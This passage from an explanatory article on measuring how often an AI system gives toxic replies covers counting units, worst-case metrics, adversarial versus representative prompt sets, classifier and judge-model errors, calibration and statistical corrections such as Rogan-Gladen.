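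Whether a reclaimed slur is toxic depends on who says it and to whom. A user may apply one to themselves, but an assistant does not belong to the group, so the guidelines must specify whether it may repeat the word. They also need a rule for fiction, since a user may ask the assistant to write a villain's insults. Raters can apply these rules only if they see the whole conversation.

### Replies, conversations and users

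A deployer can count toxic replies, conversations that contain at least one, or users who have received at least one. If 0.5% of replies are toxic and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} = 9.5\%.$$

With 25 replies it is 11.8%. A company could truthfully report either 0.5% or 9.5% for the same assistant, as long as it names the unit.

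Real replies are not independent, because hostile users tend to stay hostile. In the earlier mix, 90% of prompts are ordinary (0.1% toxic replies) and 10% are hostile (4.1%). If each conversation contains only one kind of prompt, a toxic reply appears in 2.0% of ordinary 20-reply conversations and 56.7% of hostile ones, or 7.5% overall. The rate per reply is still 0.5%, but the toxic replies fall in fewer conversations than they would if replies were independent. Anyone who needs a rate per conversation should therefore count conversations directly.

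The choice of unit can also change how much a model seems to have improved. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because the new model makes more claims per reply. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI judges only the final reply in its standard safety tests, but every assistant reply in its simulated conversations about mental health.

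### Averages, thresholds and worst cases

Many classifiers give each reply a score between 0 and 1. Researchers can summarise these scores with the mean, the share above a threshold such as 0.5, or the worst score among several replies to the same prompt.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, made the last approach popular. They cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five language models as prompts, and had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API scored the continuations. If *s*(*y*) is the score of continuation *y*, their two summaries are

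$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{i \le 25} s(y_i)\Big], \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \Pr\Big(\max_{i \le 25} s(y_i) \ge 0.5\Big).$$

One metric is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, these were 0.75 and 87% on toxic prompts, and 0.52 and 50% on non-toxic ones.

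Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability are much higher than the more familiar mean score and share of replies above the threshold. Suppose the imaginary assistant's toxic replies all score 0.9, its other replies score 0.05, and each reply has a 0.5% chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt. Its mean score is 0.054, and 0.5% of its replies are above the threshold. Over 25 samples per prompt, its expected maximum toxicity is 0.15 and its toxicity probability is 11.8%.

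Both worst-case summaries also rise with the number of samples. When Gehman and colleagues sampled from five models without a prompt, the expected maximum toxicity exceeded 0.5 within 100 samples for all five, and 0.9 within 1,000 samples for most. A worst-case figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many samples were used.

A toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores above the toxicity threshold, not the share of output that is toxic. GPT-2's was 48% on non-toxic prompts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the same model, and only 4.2% scored above the threshold. The two results are compatible. If every prompt carried the same risk, 2.6% per continuation would produce 48% over 25, and the average must be higher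 if the risk varies between prompts. The comparison is rough because the later study used part of the prompt set and scored the text years afterwards.

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) applied both summaries to seven open models, using prompts from the DecodingTrust test suite. The table gives their results for two base models and the versions of those models further trained to follow instructions.

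| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 99.5% | 0.35 | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 98.8% | 0.35 | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 | 62.8% | 0.22 | 2.6% |

The instruction-tuned versions did better on both kinds of prompt, but the paper's description of toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, expressed as a percentage, cannot be right. Mistral 7B's average score on toxic prompts would then be 0.995, which is impossible if its expected maximum is 0.86. The percentages look more like the original measure, the share of prompts with at least one continuation over the threshold. But the paper does not give the number of continuations per prompt, so readers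 cannot convert its percentages into a rate per reply or compare them with the 2020 results.

### Hostile and representative prompts

An adversarial test set consists of prompts chosen because they are likely to make a model fail. A representative set is a random sample of what users send. *RealToxicityPrompts* is closer to an adversarial set. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity bands, giving the most toxic band as much weight as the mildest.

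Adversarial sets are good for finding failures. The imaginary assistant would write about 25 toxic replies to 5,000 representative prompts and about 205 to 5,000 hostile ones, which gives its developers far more to study. Representative samples can also miss rare failures. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a particular trick, a representative sample of 5,000 has a 95% chance of missing it.

But the adversarial result, 4.1%, measures toxicity only on hostile prompts. The assistant's overall toxicity rate also depends on how often those prompts arrive and how it handles the rest. For example, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's harassment policy on 17.8% of a set of difficult prompts, but the company estimated that it did so in about 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic.

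An adversarial set also does not reliably show which of two models would be less toxic in use. Suppose a rival assistant is toxic on 2% of hostile prompts, half the first assistant's rate, and on 0.5% of ordinary ones. With the same mix of users, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.65%, which is higher than the first assistant's 0.5%. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests therefore does not by itself show which model is less toxic in ordinary use.

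It is equally mistaken to treat a representative result as an adversarial one. An overall rate of 0.5% understates the risk for a deployer who expects an organised group to attack the assistant, because the relevant rate is then 4.1% or higher. Wallach and colleagues therefore advise choosing the population to suit the purpose of the measurement.

### A specification for the assistant

The table shows these choices for the imaginary assistant, whose deployer wants to know how often it produces abuse in ordinary use. The assistant's true toxicity rate of 0.5% is what this procedure would measure if raters could label every reply.

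| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Definition | A reply is toxic if the assistant, in its own voice, insults, demeans or threatens a person or group, or uses a slur against them |
| Exclusions | Swearing aimed at nobody; quotations and translations the user asked for; insults between characters in requested fiction; false statements and dangerous advice, which have their own metrics |
| Question to raters | "Does the assistant's last reply insult, demean or threaten a person or group?" Yes, no or unsure |
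| Context | The whole conversation up to and including the reply |
| Raters | Three trained people per reply; if the reply concerns one of the social groups named in the guidelines, at least two of them belong to it |
| Combining votes | Toxic if at least two answer yes; "unsure" counts as no, and the deployer publishes the share of unsure votes |
| Unit | One reply, as the user sees it |
| Summary | Toxic replies divided by all replies in the sample; separately, the share of whole conversations with at least one toxic reply |
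| System | A named version of the model, with its standing instructions and output filters switched on |
| Prompts | A random sample of all prompts from the past 28 days, with hostile ones at their natural share |
| Adversarial set | A separate collection of hostile prompts for finding failures, with its own result, which never enters the toxicity rate |

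## Choosing an estimator and testing it against human labels

The imaginary assistant writes a million replies a day, and three trained raters can label only a few thousand. To cover more, the deployer needs an automatic estimator that applies the specification's definition of toxicity roughly as the raters would, and has to know how often it is wrong. The deployer can describe its errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of toxic replies that the estimator flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Both treat the labels of raters who follow the specification as correct.

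### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest estimator is a program that flags any reply containing a word from a list. It takes almost no compute, anyone can inspect it, and it gives the same answer every time. Its main weaknesses are that it ignores context and goes out of date. People coin slang partly to get past keyword filters, and the program misses a new word until somebody notices it and adds it to the list. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of "alky" for alcohol.

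A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labeled. Training adjusts it until its scores, usually between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. The deployer then picks a threshold above which a reply counts as toxic. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. It is fast and cheap to run, but labeling takes time and money, and changing the policy means retraining it. Perspective API is the best-known example, and its biases are well documented.

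Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, separate two reasons why a toxicity classifier errs. Raters disagree about some texts, and more training data will not change that. Other texts contain new words or misspellings missing from the classifier's training data, and more data would help with those. To imitate real use, they trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions from 2004 to 2015 and applied them to comments on about 50 news sites from 2015 to 2017. The news comments had different topics and slang, and 2.5% of them were toxic, compared with 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments. An assistant's replies differ even more from Wikipedia discussions, because a machine wrote them and most are polite.

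### Guard models and judge models

A guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to read a conversation and write a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by a category such as hate. Open examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The label also comes with a score. If *z*<sub>u</sub> and *z*<sub>s</sub> are the model's raw scores for the tokens "unsafe" and "safe", the software computes

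$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}.$$

This is a next-token probability restricted to two tokens, but it comes from a separate model trained on labelled conversations, not from the generator. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety models on 100 replies, half of which a majority of three people had judged harmful. Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 98% and specificity from 78% to 90%.

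A judge model takes two inputs, a written policy and the text to label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a label. A deployer can change the definition by editing the policy, and can read the reasoning to see why a reply got its label. OpenAI trained an in-house version by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

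This reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. In some areas, the company therefore runs small classifiers over everything and sends only what they select to the reasoning model. This saves computing power, but any toxic replies the classifiers miss never reach the reasoning model. If the classifiers pass on 95% of toxic replies and the reasoning model flags 90% of those, their combined sensitivity is 85.5%.

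In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of test inputs correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for the in-house version. An input counted as correct only if the model got it right under several policies at once, which lowers the score. For example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would score 46%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks.

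### Reward models and activation classifiers

A reward model looks like a ready-made estimator, since it already gives each reply a number. According to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, one common type is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single score. Its training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a note of which one people preferred. If the scores are *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that people prefer reply A is

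$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so nothing in training makes 0, or any other score, the line between toxic and harmless. The added constant could also differ from prompt to prompt. A deployer would have to use human labels to find a threshold and then check that it holds across prompts. The survey also covers "generative" reward models, which are judge models that write out a verdict on a reply.

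An activation classifier uses the generator's internal activations as input while it writes, which adds little computation because the generator produces them anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such classifiers in two of the three GPT-5.6 models. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check confirms this or rules it out. OpenAI reports that its layered safeguards as a whole caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in a deliberately hard test and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. These figures don't measure the activation classifiers separately, and they don't cover toxicity or false alarms.

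Such a classifier is better suited to blocking replies than to measuring a rate over time. It requires access to the model's internals, and because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains a separate classifier for each. A difference between two models' measured rates could therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

### Human raters

People supply the reference labels, but their labels are also estimates, which cost money and can be wrong. Reading abuse all day is also unpleasant. The annotators who labelled data for Alloula and colleagues received extra pay for safety work, access to mental health support and a warning about the content, and they could skip anything distressing.

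When toxicity is rare, even careful raters can make enough mistakes to distort its measured rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, the researchers labelled 2,370 replies and hired people to label another 4,272. The hired raters had to pass a ten-example quiz first. The researchers checked 90 of the raters' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. That is a good result for a set full of harmful and borderline replies. But wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the imaginary assistant's harmless replies would double its apparent toxicity rate, so its specification requires two votes out of three.

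Human review can also be combined with a classifier. Kivlichan and colleagues found that when people can review only some comments, they should review the ones the classifier is least sure about rather than the ones it scores as most toxic. This is good advice for moderation but not for measurement, because a sample of uncertain cases contains none of the errors the classifier makes confidently.

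### The generator as its own judge

A deployer can also use the generator itself to detect toxicity. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) introduced this idea in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. They gave a language model a text, asked whether the text contained, for example, a threat, and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

A model that judges its own text uses the same weights to recognise an insult as to write one, but these are different tasks. Self-judgement is therefore a separate estimator and needs to be tested against human labels like any other.

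In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies from six models, including itself. It labelled between 4.8% and 21.9% of its own replies harmful, depending on the wording of its instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-Mini judged its own advice on matters such as finance and found every reply safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 found most of the same replies unsafe. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was closer to the truth.

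### Testing an estimator

To test an estimator, the deployer first collects replies that the model being measured gave to real users' prompts. Raters label the replies according to the specification without seeing the estimator's labels, which could sway them. The deployer then compares the raters' labels with the estimator's.

The human-labelled sample has to include replies that the estimator did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for replies that one automatic judge had already flagged, so its data cannot show how many harmful replies that judge missed. The restriction was sensible, since most attacks on a model fail and labelling thousands of refusals wastes money.

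Doubtful cases should stay in the test set as well. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, which left 132 that were clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). The sample deliberately favoured replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so these figures don't measure accuracy in ordinary use. The comparison excluded the other 108 replies, but a deployer's estimator has to label such replies too. Under the assistant's specification, an "unsure" vote counts as no, so a doubtful reply still gets a reference label.

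Some estimators occasionally return no verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, one judge model's safety filter blocked its verdicts on some replies, disproportionately those that violated the standard. If the deployer drops such cases, the count will miss toxic replies. It is better to report them separately or have people judge them.

The denominators for a judge's error rates are easy to get wrong. Sensitivity should be calculated over the unsafe replies only, and specificity over the safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares an automatic judge with two human experts on 270 replies. The judge missed 26 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both percentages divide by all 270 replies. It also reports that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct,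 which implies about 195 unsafe replies and 75 safe ones. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when toxicity is rare. A random sample of 2,000 of the assistant's replies would contain about ten toxic ones. If the estimator flagged nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to over 99%. The deployer will need to add toxic replies from elsewhere, such as the adversarial set, though these may be easier or harder to spot than those in ordinary use. Specificity is easier to measure because almost every reply in the random sample is non-toxic.

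Finally, the deployer should repeat the calculation for each language, dialect and topic. Suppose an estimator has a specificity of 99% overall, but 99.3% on replies in standard English and 93.3% on the 5% of replies in a dialect. The dialect replies then produce a third of the false alarms, and the assistant will look far more toxic towards people who speak that dialect. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese text and found that errors varied widely both between judges and between topics. One judge disagreed with the reference labels on about a third of the replies in one category and on nearly all of those in another.

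### False alarms when toxicity is rare

Suppose an estimator passes its test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The deployer runs it on 100,000 replies, of which 500 are toxic.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The estimator reports a toxicity rate of 1.445%, almost three times the true 0.5%. Only 450 of its 1,445 flags, or 31%, are right. A 1% error rate on harmless replies sounds small, but there are 199 harmless replies for every toxic one. In general, if *T* is the true toxicity rate,

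$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times T + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-T).$$

If the deployer knew both error rates exactly, they could calculate the 0.5% from the 1.445%. But a test only estimates the error rates, so the choice of estimator still matters.

At low rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. An estimator that detected all 500 toxic replies but had the same specificity would give an estimate of 1.495%, which is further from the true rate. Raising specificity to 99.9% while keeping sensitivity at 90% would lower the estimate to 0.55%.

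False alarms also make improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version of the assistant halved the true rate to 0.25%, the original estimator would report 1.22%, which is only 15% below its estimate for the old version.

Common summary scores conceal the problem. The estimator in the table is 98.96% accurate, while a program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate. Many papers report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right:

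$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

On a test set that is half toxic, this estimator would have an F1 score of 94%. On the assistant's replies, its F1 score is 46% because a smaller share of them is toxic, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has an F1 score of 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot. That score is useful for comparing the model with others on the same set, but a deployer can't calculate a false alarm rate from it.

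Whether an estimator reports too much or too little toxicity also depends on how common toxicity is. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* flagged about 179 replies when about 195 were unsafe, so the paper treats its measured rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for that test because most of the replies were unsafe, but with the same error rates on the imaginary assistant's traffic, the judge would report a toxicity rate of about 14%. Three of the judges in *UDHRBench* miss violations more often than they raise false alarms, while another does the opposite. That balance would also shift with a different mix of replies, so it means little by itself.

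Rates in deployed systems can be lower than 0.5%. OpenAI forecast that an automatic grader would find harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that the grader's labels may be imprecise for behaviour this rare. If that were the true rate, an estimator with the error rates in the table would produce about 8 correct flags and 1,000 false ones per 100,000 turns.

### Calibration of the scores

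A score can carry more information than a yes-or-no label. If the score is calibrated, the deployer can estimate the toxicity rate by averaging it over a random sample, without choosing a threshold.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked whether guard models have this property. They sorted each model's predictions into bins *B*<sub>m</sub> by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

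$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

which is the average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right. On four sets of labelled replies, the average error of nine models ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%, far above the gaps that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found for base models predicting the next token. The usual fault was overconfidence, and several models made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%.

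A guard model that is well calibrated on a benchmark will usually be badly calibrated on an assistant's traffic, because toxicity is much rarer there. Suppose a score is calibrated on data that are half toxic, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the assistant's toxic replies look like the toxic texts in those data, and its harmless replies look like the harmless ones, but only 0.5% of its replies are toxic, the odds shrink by a factor of 199, to about 0.045 to 1. A reply with a score of 0.9 then has a 4.3% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API's scores are based on an assumed even split between toxic and harmless texts.

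Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled examples. Liu and colleagues found that it improved the calibration of guard models on replies. But it can't correct for a different share of toxic text, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. To correct for that, the deployer has to refit the scores on labelled replies from the assistant itself.

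### When the replies are unfamiliar

Estimators work best on text like their training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an early measurement of this effect in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They gave one small reward model trained on English a text as the prompt and two summaries as the responses. Accuracy was how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred, so guessing would give 50%. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

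| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar prompts reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, and its calibration improved somewhat. Unfamiliar responses reduced its advantage over guessing by about 30%, without a matching drop in its confidence.

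In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but when they changed many, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. The scores were therefore most misleading on slightly altered text, which a deployer is also least likely to notice. They also tried to detect unfamiliar text automatically from the reward scores, but a detector that caught 95% of the translated responses also flagged about 71% of the English ones.

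The study covers one small model and a task unrelated to toxicity, but later work on safety judges is consistent with its finding. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 test replies in the style of a story. Human raters who had not seen the original labels gave the new versions the same labels, so the harm was still there, but the estimators did less well than the raters.

| Estimator | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
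|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 replies, so a change of 2 points is a single reply, but the larger changes are still worrying. Three of the four estimators flagged fewer replies of both kinds when the text read like a story. If an update made an assistant's style more literary, those three would show a false drop in toxicity, and Llama Guard might show a rise. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made all four slightly more accurate.

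These specificities are not a reliable guide to ordinary traffic. The test set comes from collections built around harmful requests, so its harmless replies are probably harder to judge than a recipe or a delivery date. At 88% specificity, an estimator would flag about 12,000 of the 99,500 harmless replies in the earlier example, but measuring its specificity in use requires testing it on the assistant's own replies.

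A classifier's score can also vary with the model that wrote the replies. Liu and colleagues split one benchmark by source model and found that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60.0% on replies from Llama 2 and 91.2% on replies from Starling. Part of this gap may reflect how often each model wrote something harmful, since F1 depends on that. Either way, a good score on one model's replies is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on another's.

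Language and topic also affect a judge's reliability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated GPT-4o-Mini's replies from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and checked whether each of six judge models gave the same safety verdict in every language. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for replies about violence and similar topics. For advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the judges and was undefined for GPT-4o-Mini, whose verdict never varied. Cohere's Command A had an alpha of 0.09 even though its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, because it gave nearly every reply the same label and most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a judge can make the same mistake in every language.

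The results are worse under deliberate attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four safety judges with human labels on replies that four open models gave to attackers' prompts, and finds an average accuracy close to chance. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, because all the replies had already triggered another automatic judge, so easy refusals were missing. A judge that flags everything is also right half the time in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. But on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This matters to any deployer, because it means that agreement among several estimators can't replace human labels.

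### Whether a judge model follows its policy

Another weakness of a judge model is that its labels depend on how its prompt is worded. Zhang wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and used each one to label the same replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some versions asked for a claim-by-claim analysis or gave the judge an expert persona, but even with those features fixed, rewording changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Versions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to be stricter than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

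Wording also changed the order of models with similar rates, though DeepSeek V3 always had the highest. The effect of wording was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points. It was zero for harassment, the category closest to toxicity, but only because none of the prompts found any harassing replies. Since Zhang had no human labels, the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate. A deployer with a labelled sample can test several wordings on it, choose the best, measure its errors on fresh labels and then keep the wording fixed.

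The judge may also ignore the policy. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, mostly on users' prompts, and found that removing the policy from the instructions hardly changed the judges' accuracy. They then altered the policy. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, however neutral. On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The researchers saw the same pattern on replies.

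The judges could follow unusual instructions when these did not conflict with their training. Most labelled everything correctly under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe. But the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya mislabelled 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful in the usual sense and had nothing to do with sport. Telling the judges to sort texts into classes "1" and "2", with the same definitions but no mention of safety, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. The judges adapted better to new facts than to new rules. Explaining slang that had appeared after July 2024 raised their average F1 score by 0.06.

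This matters for the imaginary assistant because its specification is narrower than the usual idea of unsafe text. If 1% of the harmless replies contain material that the specification excludes, such as insults in requested fiction, and the judge flags all of it, specificity can't exceed 99% and the reported rate returns to about 1.4%. The deployer can check by running the judge on the human-labelled sample with and without the policy. If the verdicts on the excluded material stay the same and disagree with the raters, the judge is applying its own definition, and the deployer should try neutral class names or a different judge.

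## Correcting the measured rate for the estimator's errors

An estimator with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would put the imaginary assistant's toxicity rate at 1.445% when the true rate is 0.5%. Correcting this takes one line of arithmetic, but when toxicity is rare, a small mistake in the estimator's assumed error rates causes a large error in the corrected rate. A plain count by human raters is therefore sometimes more accurate.

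### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If *r* is the share of replies that the estimator flags and *T* is the true toxicity rate, the earlier formula for the reported rate can be rearranged as

$$r = (1-\text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,T.$$

Solving for *T* gives

$$T = \frac{r+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} = \frac{0.01445+0.99-1}{0.90+0.99-1} = \frac{0.00445}{0.89} = 0.5\%.$$

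Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator is the flag rate minus the 1% that the estimator would flag if every reply were harmless. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is the flag rate on toxic replies (90%) minus the flag rate on harmless ones (1%). If *J* is 0, the estimator flags toxic and harmless replies equally often, so its flags carry no information about toxicity.

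The correction needs human labels, because the flag rate alone does not determine the true rate. An assistant that is never toxic would also have a flag rate of 1.445% if the estimator's specificity were 98.555%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows in general that limits on the error rates give limits on the true rate. If the deployer knows only that sensitivity is at least 80% and that specificity is between 98.6% and 99.5%, the true rate could be anything from 0.05% to 1.2%.

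An estimator that flags almost nothing causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judge models that check automated transaction agents and detect only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. A judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula can recover the true rate there. If a judge with this sensitivity flags 10% of cases, the correction gives a true rate of 29% to 56%, which the paper presents only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

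### Why the correction is fragile at low rates

Suppose the deployer measured specificity on 1,000 harmless replies, of which the estimator wrongly flagged 10. Another 1,000 replies would probably have produced a slightly different count. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99\times 0.01}{1000}} = 0.31 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The correction multiplies an error in specificity by (1 − *T*)/*J* = 0.995/0.89, or about 1.12, so the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 0.5% ± 0.7 percentage points. It includes zero even though the calculation treats the flag rate and the sensitivity as exactly known.

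If the test had produced 6 false alarms instead of 10, the corrected rate would be 0.95%. With 14 it would be 0.05%, and with 15 it would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review that uses the correction, follows the common convention of setting negative rates to zero. Such a zero means only that there were no more flags than the expected number of false alarms, and is not evidence that the assistant is never toxic.

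Running the estimator on more replies does not reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the human-labelled sample. To bring the margin of error from specificity down to 0.1 points, raters would need to label about 47,500 harmless replies. They could reach the same margin by labelling about 19,000 random replies and counting the toxic ones. Sensitivity matters much less, because measuring it on 100 toxic replies would add a standard error of less than 0.02 points.

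A correction can also undo a published result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used an automatic scorer to measure a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, and the paper concludes that the result "cannot support a headline".

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest tunes its judge's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms, and therefore normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect.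 Under the first condition, the assistant's deployer could skip the correction only if specificity were above about 99.95%.

### Labelling the flagged and unflagged replies separately

A better plan is to have raters check the estimator's labels on the same replies it counted. The estimator flagged 1,445 of 100,000 replies and left 98,555 unflagged. Suppose raters label all the flagged replies and a random 2,000 of the unflagged ones.

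Of the flagged replies, the raters confirm 450 and reject 995, so the confirmed cases alone make up 0.45% of all replies. The deployer no longer needs an estimate of specificity, which was the main source of uncertainty.

The unflagged sample is used to estimate how many toxic replies the estimator missed. About 50 of the 98,555 unflagged replies are toxic, or one in 2,000, so in a sample of 2,000 the raters will find one on average and none 36% of the time. If they find one, the estimated number of misses is 98,555/2,000 = 49, and the overall toxicity rate comes to 0.50%. But finding one is compatible with anything from 1 to about 275 misses, so the overall rate could be between 0.45% and 0.72%. If they find none, there could still be up to about 180 misses, and the overall rate could be as high as 0.63%.

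Misses therefore remain hard to count, but this is a much better use of 3,445 labels than the alternatives. Raters would find about 17 toxic replies in a random sample of that size, which gives an interval from 0.29% to 0.79%, nearly twice as wide as this method's.

The raters must take particular care with the unflagged sample, because each toxic label there represents 49 replies, so one mistaken label adds 0.05 points to the toxicity rate. The deployer should have more people check every toxic label in the sample.

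### Prediction-powered inference

Often the deployer already has human labels for a random sample of replies and wants to combine them with the estimator's labels on a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this, based on an older technique from survey statistics. For a toxicity rate it has three steps:

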